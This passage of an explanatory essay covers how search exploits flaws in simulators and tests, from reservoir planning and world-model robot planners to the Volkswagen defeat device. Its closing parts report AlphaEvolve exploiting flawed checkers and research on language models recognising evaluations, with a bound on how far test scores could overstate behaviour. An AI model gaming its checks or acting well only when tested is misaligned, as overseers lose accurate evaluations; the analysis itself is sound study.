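The right side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With 400 scenarios and 95% confidence, it limits the failure rate as follows:

| Settings | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 34 | 10.9% |

According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), this formula gives the exact probability for problems in which exactly d scenarios determine the solution, so nobody can improve on it for those problems. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) lists the other conditions. The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, some plan must be acceptable in all of them, and the problem must be non-degenerate, which roughly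 means that the scenarios that matter are enough by themselves to determine the solution.

The number of settings matters because, as *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) puts it, at most d "support constraints" determine the solution. These come from scenarios whose removal would change the plan. A short argument shows why this limits the average failure rate:

- Draw 401 scenarios, set one aside at random, and apply the rule to the other 400.
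- The resulting plan can fail in the scenario set aside only if including that scenario would have changed the plan.
- At most d of the 401 scenarios have this property, and each is equally likely to be the one set aside.
- The average failure rate is therefore at most d/401, or 8.5% for 34 settings.

The argument works for the plan that the rule produces, but not for every plan that is acceptable in all 400 scenarios. The lookup plan is also acceptable in all 400, yet it fails in 30% of new ones. The planner didn't find this plan by solving the agency's optimization problem, so Campi and Garatti's formula doesn't apply.

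We can still apply the same argument if we know how the planner works. Suppose the planner starts with the ordinary plan and adds a row to the table for every scenario in which that plan fails. Out of 401 scenarios, about 120 get a row, and removing any of those scenarios would change the plan. The average failure rate is therefore about 120/401, or 30%, which is correct. An agency that received only the finished table couldn't do this calculation.

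Campi and Garatti later generalized this kind of reasoning. In *Wait and judge*, they count the support scenarios after solving the problem. If there are only k, the guarantee is nearly as good as if the problem had had k settings from the start. *The risk of making decisions from data* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) extends the results to non-convex problems and other kinds of decisions.

Even there, the guarantee applies to a fixed procedure that turns any set of scenarios into a decision. The decision must not depend on the order of the scenarios. Adding scenarios must change the decision if it doesn't handle all of them, and leave it unchanged otherwise. The evolutionary searches used in water planning don't generally meet these conditions, because an extra scenario can alter the course of the search even if the current best rule handles it.

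The agency therefore has to run the procedure itself, or at least rerun it to check the planner's result. It also has to fix the objective before anyone sees the scenarios. A planner who can adjust the objective afterwards may be able to make the procedure select a plan that passed by luck.

### The generator score is still not the real value

All of these guarantees limit the distance between the ensemble score and the generator score, but they don't limit model error. Garatti and Campi (2023) point out that the scenario approach works for any probability distribution and that the user doesn't need to know the distribution. The other guarantees share this strength, but it also means that they apply to whatever process produced the scenarios, whether or not that process is realistic. If the generator draws too few long droughts, every fresh hidden ensemble will also contain too few.

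In the example at the start, a plan had a generator score of 71% but held supply only 64% of the time on the real river. If the agency tested it on 10,000 fresh hidden scenarios, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points, and the score would almost certainly be close to 71%.

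## Why harder search finds the simulator's errors

Fresh hidden scenarios don't reveal the simulator's errors. In the first example of model error, the simulator's errors accounted for only 3 points, but a search can find plans for which they account for far more.

### A reservoir that drains below its outlet

A dam can't release water that sits below its lowest opening. Suppose the people who wrote the agency's simulator forgot this. Their program subtracts each release from storage until storage reaches zero, so a plan can keep delivering water that a real dam would hold back.

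One plan depends on this flaw. It makes no early cutbacks in a drought and draws the reservoir down to almost nothing before the rain returns. In the simulator, it maintains supply in 95% of scenarios. On the real river, deliveries stop once the water level falls to the outlet, and the plan has saved no water, so it maintains supply only 40% of the time.

The plan scores about 95% on 400 fresh hidden scenarios and on 10,000. It stores no answers, and its planner may never have seen a scenario. The whole 55-point gap is model error, because every new scenario runs through the same faulty line of code.

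Suppose 1 in 10,000 random proposals uses the flaw. The chance that K proposals include at least one that does is 1 − 0.9999^K, which is about 1% for 100 proposals and 63% for 10,000. Any plan that uses the flaw will almost certainly get the top score, since other plans rarely score much above 80%. The table assumes that the agency runs enough scenarios to make sampling error negligible, and that the simulator scores all other plans correctly, with pass rates that follow the same bell curve as before (mean 70%, standard deviation 3 points).

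| Random proposals | Chance that one uses the flaw | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected real pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 78% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 90% | 55% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 40% |

Comparing more plans raises the expected real pass rate at first. The rate peaks between 77% and 78% with two or three hundred proposals and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

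The formula for luck does not predict this. The simulator scores 9,999 plans correctly and is off by 55 points on one, so the winning plan's score is accurate until the search reaches that one.

Random proposals are also a slow way to search. A plan that draws the reservoir one foot below the outlet passes slightly more simulated scenarios than a plan that stops at the outlet. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the deeper plan and tries variants of it, some of which go two feet below. It can therefore reach the flaw in far fewer than 10,000 trials, and a planner who has read the code and knows how dams work needs only one trial.

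### Two models that disagree about a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a wrong world model must misrank some plans. In the paper, a world model gives the probability of each next state of the world after each action. It does the work of both the generator and the simulator. The paper assumes the reward is right and only the world model is wrong.

It calls a model exploitable if there are two plans, A and B, such that

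real value of A > real value of B, and simulated value of B > simulated value of A

An agency that trusts the simulator would then choose B over A and be worse off. The definition depends only on how the simulator ranks plans, so a simulator that overrates every plan by five points is not exploitable.

The theorem applies when the set of available plans contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes some plan and every plan obtained by a sufficiently small change to that plan's action probabilities. If neither the simulator nor the real world gives all plans the same value, then either the two rank all the plans identically or there is a reversed pair.

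The theorem rules out the possibility that the two rankings differ only in ties, where the simulator gives equal scores to plans that are really unequal but never puts a worse plan ahead of a better one. The theorem is therefore not circular, although it may sound that way because two different rankings must differ somewhere.

A plan with two adjustable settings shows why. One is the probability of cutting deliveries in a dry year, and the other is the probability of cutting them in a normal year. Suppose that, near the current plan, a small step up in the first setting adds 2 units to the simulated value and 1 to the real value. A step up in the second adds 1 to the simulated value and 2 to the real value. The simulator is right that both changes help, but wrong about their relative worth. Now raise the first setting by one step and lower the second by one step:

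- The simulated value changes by 2 − 1 = +1.
- The real value changes by 1 − 2 = −1.

The old and new plans are a reversed pair. Such a trade exists whenever the two sets of slopes are not proportional. If they are proportional but have opposite signs, any change that raises one value lowers the other.

The only remaining possibility is that the slopes of the simulated and real values are proportional and have the same sign throughout the open set. A plan's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, and the slopes of such functions can't be proportional in one region but not in another. The slopes therefore match across all plans. Any change that doesn't affect the simulated value then doesn't affect the real value either, and any small change that raises one raises the other, so ranking plans by simulated value gives the same order as ranking them by real value.

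Restricting the search to good plans doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem covers the set of all plans within any fixed distance of the best one. It also covers the set of plans that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

A finite list of plans, however, contains no open set. If the list has ten very different reservoir plans, a simulator with moderate errors may well rank them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open what general condition separates safe lists from unsafe ones. It gives an example of three plans that every possible world model ranks in the same order, because one always earns the full reward, one never earns any, and the third is always in between.

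### How far ahead a slightly wrong model is safe

The paper also gives a limit on how large reversals can be. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, such as the share of a year's water demand that the reservoir meets. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, so the total reward can't exceed h = 1/(1 − γ). This number, the *effective horizon*, is roughly how many steps ahead the plan has to look.

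Let δ be the per-step error. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step. Then δ is the largest of these differences over all states and actions. For any plan, the simulated and real values differ by at most

D = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Now count a reversal only if it exceeds a tolerance ε in both directions. That is, A is better by more than ε in reality, and B is better by more than ε in the simulator. Adding the two differences shows that the amount by which the simulator overrates B, plus the amount by which it underrates A, is more than 2ε. Each amount is at most D, so such a reversal is impossible unless D is greater than ε. Setting D equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest safe horizon:

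H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a per-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1,

H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps

As a check, D at this horizon is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which is exactly the tolerance.

Nobody can improve this limit without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. In the simulator, action A is harmless and action B has a 1% chance at each step of causing permanent failure. In reality, the two are swapped. At a horizon of 11, always taking A has a simulated value of 11 and a real value of 10, while always taking B has a simulated value of 10 and a real value of 11.

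For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Looking about twice as far ahead therefore requires a per-step error about four times smaller. Looking 34 years ahead in yearly steps would require a per-step error below 0.1%.

This is demanding because the error δ is a maximum, not an average. The agency's simulator may be perfect in every state except when the water is at the outlet. If the plan calls for a release there, the simulator gives a probability of 1 that storage falls, while on the real river the probability is 0. So δ is 1, and the safe horizon is 2 steps. Checking the simulator against years of ordinary operation wouldn't reveal this error, because operating a real reservoir never produces data on releases from below its outlet.

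### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny. In the example with two settings, the slopes were 2 and 1 in the simulator and 1 and 2 in reality, and about one in five small random changes gives a reversed pair. If the slopes were 1.01 and 1 in the simulator and 1 and 1 in reality, only about one in 630 would, and the loss would be very small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. Its results also assume finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a reservoir's storage is continuous.

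A search might never choose the worse plan of a pair that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. A search that follows the simulator's slopes of 2 and 1 raises the first setting two steps for every step it raises the second. The real slopes are 1 and 2, so the real value rises by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 units, and the search improves the plan despite the error.

A longer search should help at first and then do harm. At the plan with the highest real value, the slope of real value with respect to each setting is zero, assuming no setting is at its limit. The simulator's slopes there usually aren't zero, so the search continues past that plan and the real value begins to fall. How soon it falls, and how far, depends on the simulator and the search, so researchers have to measure it.

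### Longer searches on robot tasks

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) took this measurement for planners that use learned world models. These models turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how the numbers will change when a robot acts. The planner gets an image of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is close to it. The predicted cost is the distance between the predicted result and the goal.

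They used three publicly released models, called DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences, each with 25 actions.
2. Predict the cost of each sequence and keep the 30 cheapest.
3. Draw 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30.
4. Repeat for 30 iterations and return the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

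Some tests used a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples action sequences and favours those with a low predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues carried out the plan after every iteration in a physics simulator, which stands in for the real world, and compared its cost there with the predicted cost. Each problem has one start and one goal, so the gap between the two costs comes from the world model and not from a small sample of scenarios.

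The largest effect with CEM was on Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door to reach a point in another room. DINO-WM's plans succeeded on 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 iterations. Drawing 900 sequences per iteration instead of 300 gave a success rate of 45% after 30 iterations, not significantly better than 39%.

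For each combination of model, task and planner, they counted the problems that the plan solved after at least one iteration, and how many of those the final plan failed:

| Task | Planner | World model | Share lost | Lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
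| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

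TwoRoom is another navigation task with a door, and in PointMaze the planner moves a ball through a maze. In Cube a robot arm moves a cube, in PushT a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and in Reacher the planner controls the torques on an arm's joints.

The share of solved problems that the final plan loses somewhat overstates the harm, because it counts a problem as solved if the plan succeeded at any of 30 iterations. A plan may succeed at iteration 8 and fail at iteration 9 by chance. On Cube, CEM's plans solved 76% of problems at some iteration, but at most 68% at any single iteration and 64% at the last. The final plans therefore lost 16% of the solved problems, but the success rate fell only 4 percentage points from its best iteration. On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, the success rate fell 17 points from its best iteration, which is hard to attribute to chance.

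### The flaw behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts half the true change in position, and the search exploits this by choosing actions that are too large.

The model's error on validation data was normal, so the usual check hadn't exposed the fault. Further training on corrected positions raised the success of the final plan from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, success was 84% after training on corrected positions but only 42% after the same training on the original ones. This is good evidence that the faulty positions, rather than a lack of training or something about long searches in general, caused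 most of the losses.

The search also relied more on the fault as it went on. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their real costs. At iteration 20 only 44% was, so model error accounted for most of the predicted difference between a winning candidate and a losing one.

The researchers tested whether the planner could have used any of several scores to tell failing plans from successful ones. They rated each score by the chance that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63.

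These scores failed because they are computed from the predicted future, which the search has already optimized to look like success. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Similarly, the agency's simulator would show every customer supplied at the end of each drought under the outlet plan.

Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, because the fault there rewards unusually large actions. On Cube they reached at most 0.56. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share lost on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share on Cube stayed at 16% because most failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The limit also made the final plans on Cube and TwoRoom slightly worse. A check that compares the planned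 actions with the predicted movement worked better and is discussed later with the other remedies.

### Searches that lost little

Six of the thirteen combinations lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and two lost none. With DINO-WM, the final plan succeeded on 92% of PushT problems and on every PointMaze problem. These two tests had only about 50 problems each, so the true loss rates could be around 6%. But the results rule out losses close to those on Wall, which used the same planner and the same type of model.

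Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found large gains from searching more. They compared a search of 320 candidates with the standard 9,000, on 144 episodes per task. With JEPA-WM, the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT, from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall, and from 61.8% to 77.1% on PointMaze. With DINO-WM, it rose from 16.0% to 64.6% on Wall.

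There are two likely reasons why the Wall results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Zhang and Li used a version of DINO-WM that JEPA-WM's developers had trained for comparison, not the original release, so it may not have had the same fault. They also measured only two sizes of search. If success peaked between those sizes and then declined, the larger search could still have done better than the smaller one.

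Replanning also recovers many failures. The robot carries out part of a plan, checks where it is, and plans again. This raised JEPA-WM's success on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0%. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, DINO-WM reached 88% on Wall after a second plan, compared with 39% for one long search. But the released procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans get worse, so this improvement isn't all due to replanning.

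A water agency can replan by revising its rules every few years, but it can't refill a reservoir that the old rules have drained.

### When more search helps

A planner can fail because its search was too short or because its model rates a bad plan too highly. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these causes by using tasks with a known solution. They compared the model's predicted cost for that solution with its predicted costs for the plans the search had tried. If the known solution has the lowest predicted cost, the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. Otherwise, the model rates a failing plan at least as highly as the known solution.

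On PushT, the model predicted a lower cost for the known solution than for the plan the search chose in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, this happened in none of DINO-WM's 67 failures. When the search was made four times larger, DINO-WM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112, even though the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, but a difference this size could easily be chance.

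Tasks differ in many ways besides the quality of the model, so Jia and colleagues also kept the task fixed and damaged the model by storing the numbers in its predictor less and less precisely. With DINO-WM on PushT, the share of failures caused by the model rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. With JEPA-WM, the model caused most failures only at 4 bits or below. This shows more directly that model error determines whether a longer search helps.

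Their explanation uses the earlier formula for the best of N candidates, σ × √(2 ln N), but σ now measures how much the model's prediction errors vary between plans. Running more scenarios reduces sampling noise but leaves this σ unchanged. The formula also assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas a search that learns from its scores can move toward plans whose errors vary more, so the formula may understate the errors the search finds.

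Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report such a move in *CriticJEPA*. Their planner follows slopes, as in the example with two settings, to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Over the first 10 steps of the search, the real distance from the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 (in the model's own units). It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. The gap between the real and predicted distances almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. In this case, a longer search mainly made the forecast less accurate and did little harm to the plan.

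Given eight action sequences recorded from earlier runs, the same model still picked the best one 27% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. When the eight sequences came from the search instead, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than guessing.

Zhang and Li found a similar drop in accuracy on the planner's final candidates. They suggest that the surviving candidates are so alike that even a small error can scramble their order. This probably explains only part of the result in the maze. There the model overestimated the recorded sequences by 1.9 units on average and those produced by the search by 17.4, a difference that similarity alone wouldn't cause.

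### Does the planner have to intend it?

A blind search is enough to find a simulator's errors, and it can find ones that the simulator's developers don't know about. None of these planners looked for errors deliberately. CEM, for example, draws random sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and draws again.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one from 1997, Feldt tried to evolve a program to stop aircraft gently as they land on a carrier. Programs that looked nearly perfect appeared almost at once, but they braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

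In another case, virtual creatures learned to swim at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The rapid movements made errors in the simulated physics add up, which gave the creatures free energy. After the researcher fixed this and a similar bug, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Fixing one fault isn't always enough. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists ruled this out, the search found a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

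The collection shows that a searcher can benefit from a fault without knowing about it. It can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because people remembered these stories for being surprising.

Knowing about a flaw reduces or eliminates the search needed to find it. In the reservoir example, a random search needs 10,000 proposals on average to reach a plan that uses the outlet flaw. A planner who suspects that the simulator handles low storage badly can concentrate on plans that empty the reservoir. If 1 in 50 of those plans uses the flaw, the planner has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 proposals. A planner who knows the flaw can write such a plan directly, without testing any proposals.

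Programs that use a language model to write new candidates may fall between these cases, since their proposals draw on what the model has learned about the subject. One such program is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical objects with special properties. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve took advantage of flaws in the programs that checked its candidates. Some of these programs tested a condition at a limited number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere, so a function that must never be negative could pass while dipping below zero between the points. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the language model recognized the gap or the search just kept what scored well.

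Whether a plan exploits the flaw by chance or deliberately doesn't matter for judging the finished plan, since the outlet plan holds supply 40% of the time either way. But it matters a great deal for the agency's precautions. Limiting a random search to 100 proposals keeps the chance of hitting the flaw at 1%, and stopping DINO-WM's search on Wall after 11 iterations would have avoided the later decline. Neither limit affects a planner who already knows the flaw. When the agency repairs the outlet, a blind search has to find another error from scratch, while a planner with a better model of the river may already know of several.

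## Plans that behave differently when they are being tested

The outlet plan looks good because the simulator gets its consequences wrong. Even when a simulator gets every consequence right, a plan can mislead an agency if something in the plan can distinguish a simulated future from a real one.

### A plan that checks for missing readings

Suppose the simulator is now correct and the generator draws droughts with the right frequency. The generator supplies a flow reading for every day, but gauges on the real river freeze or lose power, so about one daily reading in 100 is missing. Nobody added these gaps to the generator, because they don't affect the water.

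An irrigation district wants large deliveries. Generous rules would provide them but maintain supply only 50% of the time, so the agency would reject those rules. Cautious rules maintain supply 78% of the time. The district submits a plan that follows the cautious rules for one year, then switches to the generous rules if any reading has been missing by then and otherwise keeps to the cautious ones.

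Simulated years have no missing readings, so the plan never switches and scores 78%. On the real river, each day's reading has a 1% chance of being missing, so the chance of a full year without a gap is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. The plan therefore almost always switches there, and its real value is about 51%.

A *test-conditional plan* like this one contains a condition that is true in simulated futures and false in the world, and it acts well only when the condition holds. The whole gap is the part of model error that comes from the generator, but a hydrologist who compared the simulated droughts with real ones would find nothing wrong. The planner can use any difference between the simulations and the world, even one that is irrelevant to the water supply.

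### Why fresh scenarios don't expose it

Drawing fresh hidden scenarios makes knowledge of particular scenarios useless. But the district's plan relies on a feature that the generator gives to all its scenarios, so the new ones have it too.

Let a be the pass rate of the cautious rules and b that of the generous ones. The condition holds in a share q of generated scenarios and a share p of real futures. If it has no other connection with whether a plan passes, then

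generator score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

real value = p × a + (1 − p) × b

gap = (q − p) × (a − b)

Here the gap is 0.974 × 28, or about 27 points. The formula doesn't include the number of scenarios, so the gap is the same whether the test uses 400 fresh scenarios or 400,000.

The guarantees against overfitting still hold, but they apply to the generator score, which really is 78%. The plan contains no information about the ensemble, so the mutual information between the two is zero. The condition takes one line of code, so a length penalty barely affects it. The open and hidden scores would agree, so the reusable holdout would deduct nothing from its budget.

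The planner also needs little access to the test scenarios. A few published ones would show that readings are never missing, and someone who has worked with river gauges might guess this without seeing any.

### How large the gap can be

The *total variation distance* d between the generator's distribution Q and the real distribution P is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It limits the gap for every plan whose result in each scenario lies between 0 and 1. If f(x) is the plan's result in scenario x,

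mean of f under Q − mean of f under P = sum over x of f(x) × (Q(x) − P(x))

The right side is largest when f(x) is 1 wherever Q(x) is greater than P(x), and 0 everywhere else. What remains is the sum of the positive differences, which equals d. So

gap ≤ d

A scenario here covers everything that affects the result, including the readings the plan receives. Errors in the simulator are in addition to this limit.

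The same number measures how well a classifier can tell the two apart. Show it one scenario, equally likely to be generated or real. If it answers "generated" whenever some event E occurs, its accuracy is

½ × Q(E) + ½ × (1 − P(E)) = ½ + ½ × (Q(E) − P(E))

The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + d)/2. The gap is at most 10 points if the best classifier is 55% accurate, and at most 50 points if it is 75% accurate.

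In the river example, the distance is only 0.01 after one day, so the best accuracy is barely above chance. After a year, the distance is 0.97 and the best accuracy is nearly 99%. A plan that can wait before committing can therefore add up differences that are tiny on any single day. The actual gap is 27 points, well below the limit of 97, because the two sets of rules differ by only 28 points.

The agency can train its own classifier, but that gives only a lower limit for d. If the classifier fails, the distributions may be close, or the agency may have used a poor method or too few real examples and missed a difference, and the planner needs only one to tell the distributions apart.

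A small d is also less reassuring when the stakes are large. If results range over L dollars instead of from 0 to 1, the limit is L × d. When d is 0.001, a pass rate can be off by at most 0.1 percentage points, but if the loss in a single scenario can reach $10 billion, the average loss can be off by $10 million.

### Evolution can produce such plans too

A plan can behave differently when tested even if its planner isn't dishonest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Ofria with self-copying computer programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Some programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs typical of the test environment, so they weren't removed.

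Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This removed the difference the programs had relied on, but replication rates still rose. Some programs now used the speed-up only part of the time, at random, so they could pass their single test by chance. More tests of each mutant would have caught these programs, but not the earlier ones.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-documented deliberate case comes from car testing. US regulators measured a new model's exhaust with the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published cycle that prescribes the speed throughout the test, so every such test was in effect the same scenario.

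Volkswagen admitted in a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had written software to recognize the standard driving cycles used in emissions tests. They wrote it after supervisors realized in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the new US limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx) and also attracted enough customers. The car ran in a mode that met the limit during a test, then switched on the road to a mode that made the emission controls much less effective.

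The cars could run cleanly, but doing so had drawbacks. The larger engines controlled emissions by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was mistakenly leaving those cars in test mode on the road. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognized a test. They also added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. In the notation above, they were trying to lower p while keeping q at 1. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

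Cars with such software passed certification for model years 2009 to 2015. Repeating the test on another new car couldn't expose the software, because that car ran through the same test cycles.

### What happened on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University made the measurements that led to the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, had hired them to test three diesel cars in ordinary driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California. A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the standard test. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

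| Average NOx, grams per km | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, standard cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

According to the plea agreement, Vehicles A and B were Volkswagen-group cars with the software. They emitted about 20 to 70 times as much on these routes as in the laboratory. Cold engines can't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the engines were warm there, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start.

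Thompson and colleagues didn't identify the cause, but they suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst or inject too little urea. They also took the low laboratory results as further confirmation that both cars were working as intended.

A gap between laboratory and road results doesn't by itself prove that a car's software detects tests. Vehicle C stayed near the limit on three routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. A laboratory cycle without steep climbs can miss this weakness even if the software works the same way in tests and ordinary driving.

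It took another 16 months to show that the software was responsible. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs. Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted using the device on 3 September.

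The road tests worked because they measured the cars when the condition the software checked for was not met, without anyone having to guess what that condition was. But it took an admission to establish why the cars behaved differently.

### How the tests changed

A week after issuing its public notice of violation, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that it might add tests to the standard cycles, using any driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The letter warned that certification might take longer but didn't describe the new tests. Software that recognizes only the published cycles would stay in road mode during such a test. CARB also announced enhanced testing of diesel cars and said it would look for similar devices from other manufacturers.

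From January 2016, Europe required new types of diesel car to undergo road tests with portable instruments as a routine part of approval, at first only for monitoring (ICCT, 2016). The next stage limited the road results for new models to 168 milligrams per kilometre by September 2017, which is 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and to 120 milligrams, or 1.5 times the laboratory limit, by January 2020.

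The problem in Europe went well beyond one company. A later ICCT white paper compiled government tests of 541 diesel cars under real-world conditions. Those approved under the older Euro 5 standard emitted on average 4.1 times their limit. This average doesn't show how many of the cars detected tests, since a laboratory cycle gentler than normal driving would also make emissions higher on the road than in the laboratory.

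Road testing can address both causes. DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on European emission rules, calls it an effective tool that forced manufacturers to use more robust NOx controls.

A car could still, in principle, recognize a road test and run cleanly only then. A valid trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes, mixes town, country and motorway driving in set proportions, and takes place between −7 °C and 35 °C. But many ordinary journeys resemble a valid trip, at least for their first hour, so the car would have to run cleanly on those too. Cheating would therefore save the manufacturer less, and more of the public's driving would be clean. The car could still pollute more outside the permitted conditions, such as below −7 °C.

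### Whether AI systems recognize tests

Developers test AI models on simulated tasks before release, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". It differs from acting on that detection, as Volkswagen's software did, and from exploiting the scorer, which means getting a high score through a fault in the scoring. A model can detect a test and behave as usual, in which case its score is still a fair guide to its behavior outside the test. It can also exploit a scorer without detecting the test, as the evolutionary searches did.

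There is fairly strong evidence that models recognize when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) examined six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5.

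This can be turned into a minimum for the distance d between the two sets of prompts. Wherever we set the probe's threshold, the share of test prompts it flags can exceed the share of deployment prompts by at most d. Plot one share against the other, and the curve lies at most d above the diagonal and never above 1. The AUROC is the area under this curve, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2

and therefore

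d ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

For an AUROC of 0.7, d is at least 0.22. If a model behaved perfectly whenever the probe flagged a test and misbehaved otherwise, its test score could be at least 22 points too high. This estimate applies only to the prompts in the study, and choosing the best of many layers may slightly inflate the AUROC. More importantly, the probe shows only that the model contains information about whether it is being tested, and the model's behaviour may not depend on that information.

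*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Signals of evaluation awareness remained after the researchers rewrote the prompts, so they didn't come only from the original wording. Changing the models' internal activations could also strengthen or weaken the signals. The paper separates whether a model recognises a test from whether that recognition affects its safety-relevant behaviour, and argues that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which was measured.

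Developers also find evaluation awareness in their own models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites reports by Google from 2025 and by Anthropic and OpenAI from 2026. Some of their measures cover what a model represents internally and others cover what it writes or does, so the figures can't be combined into a trend.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

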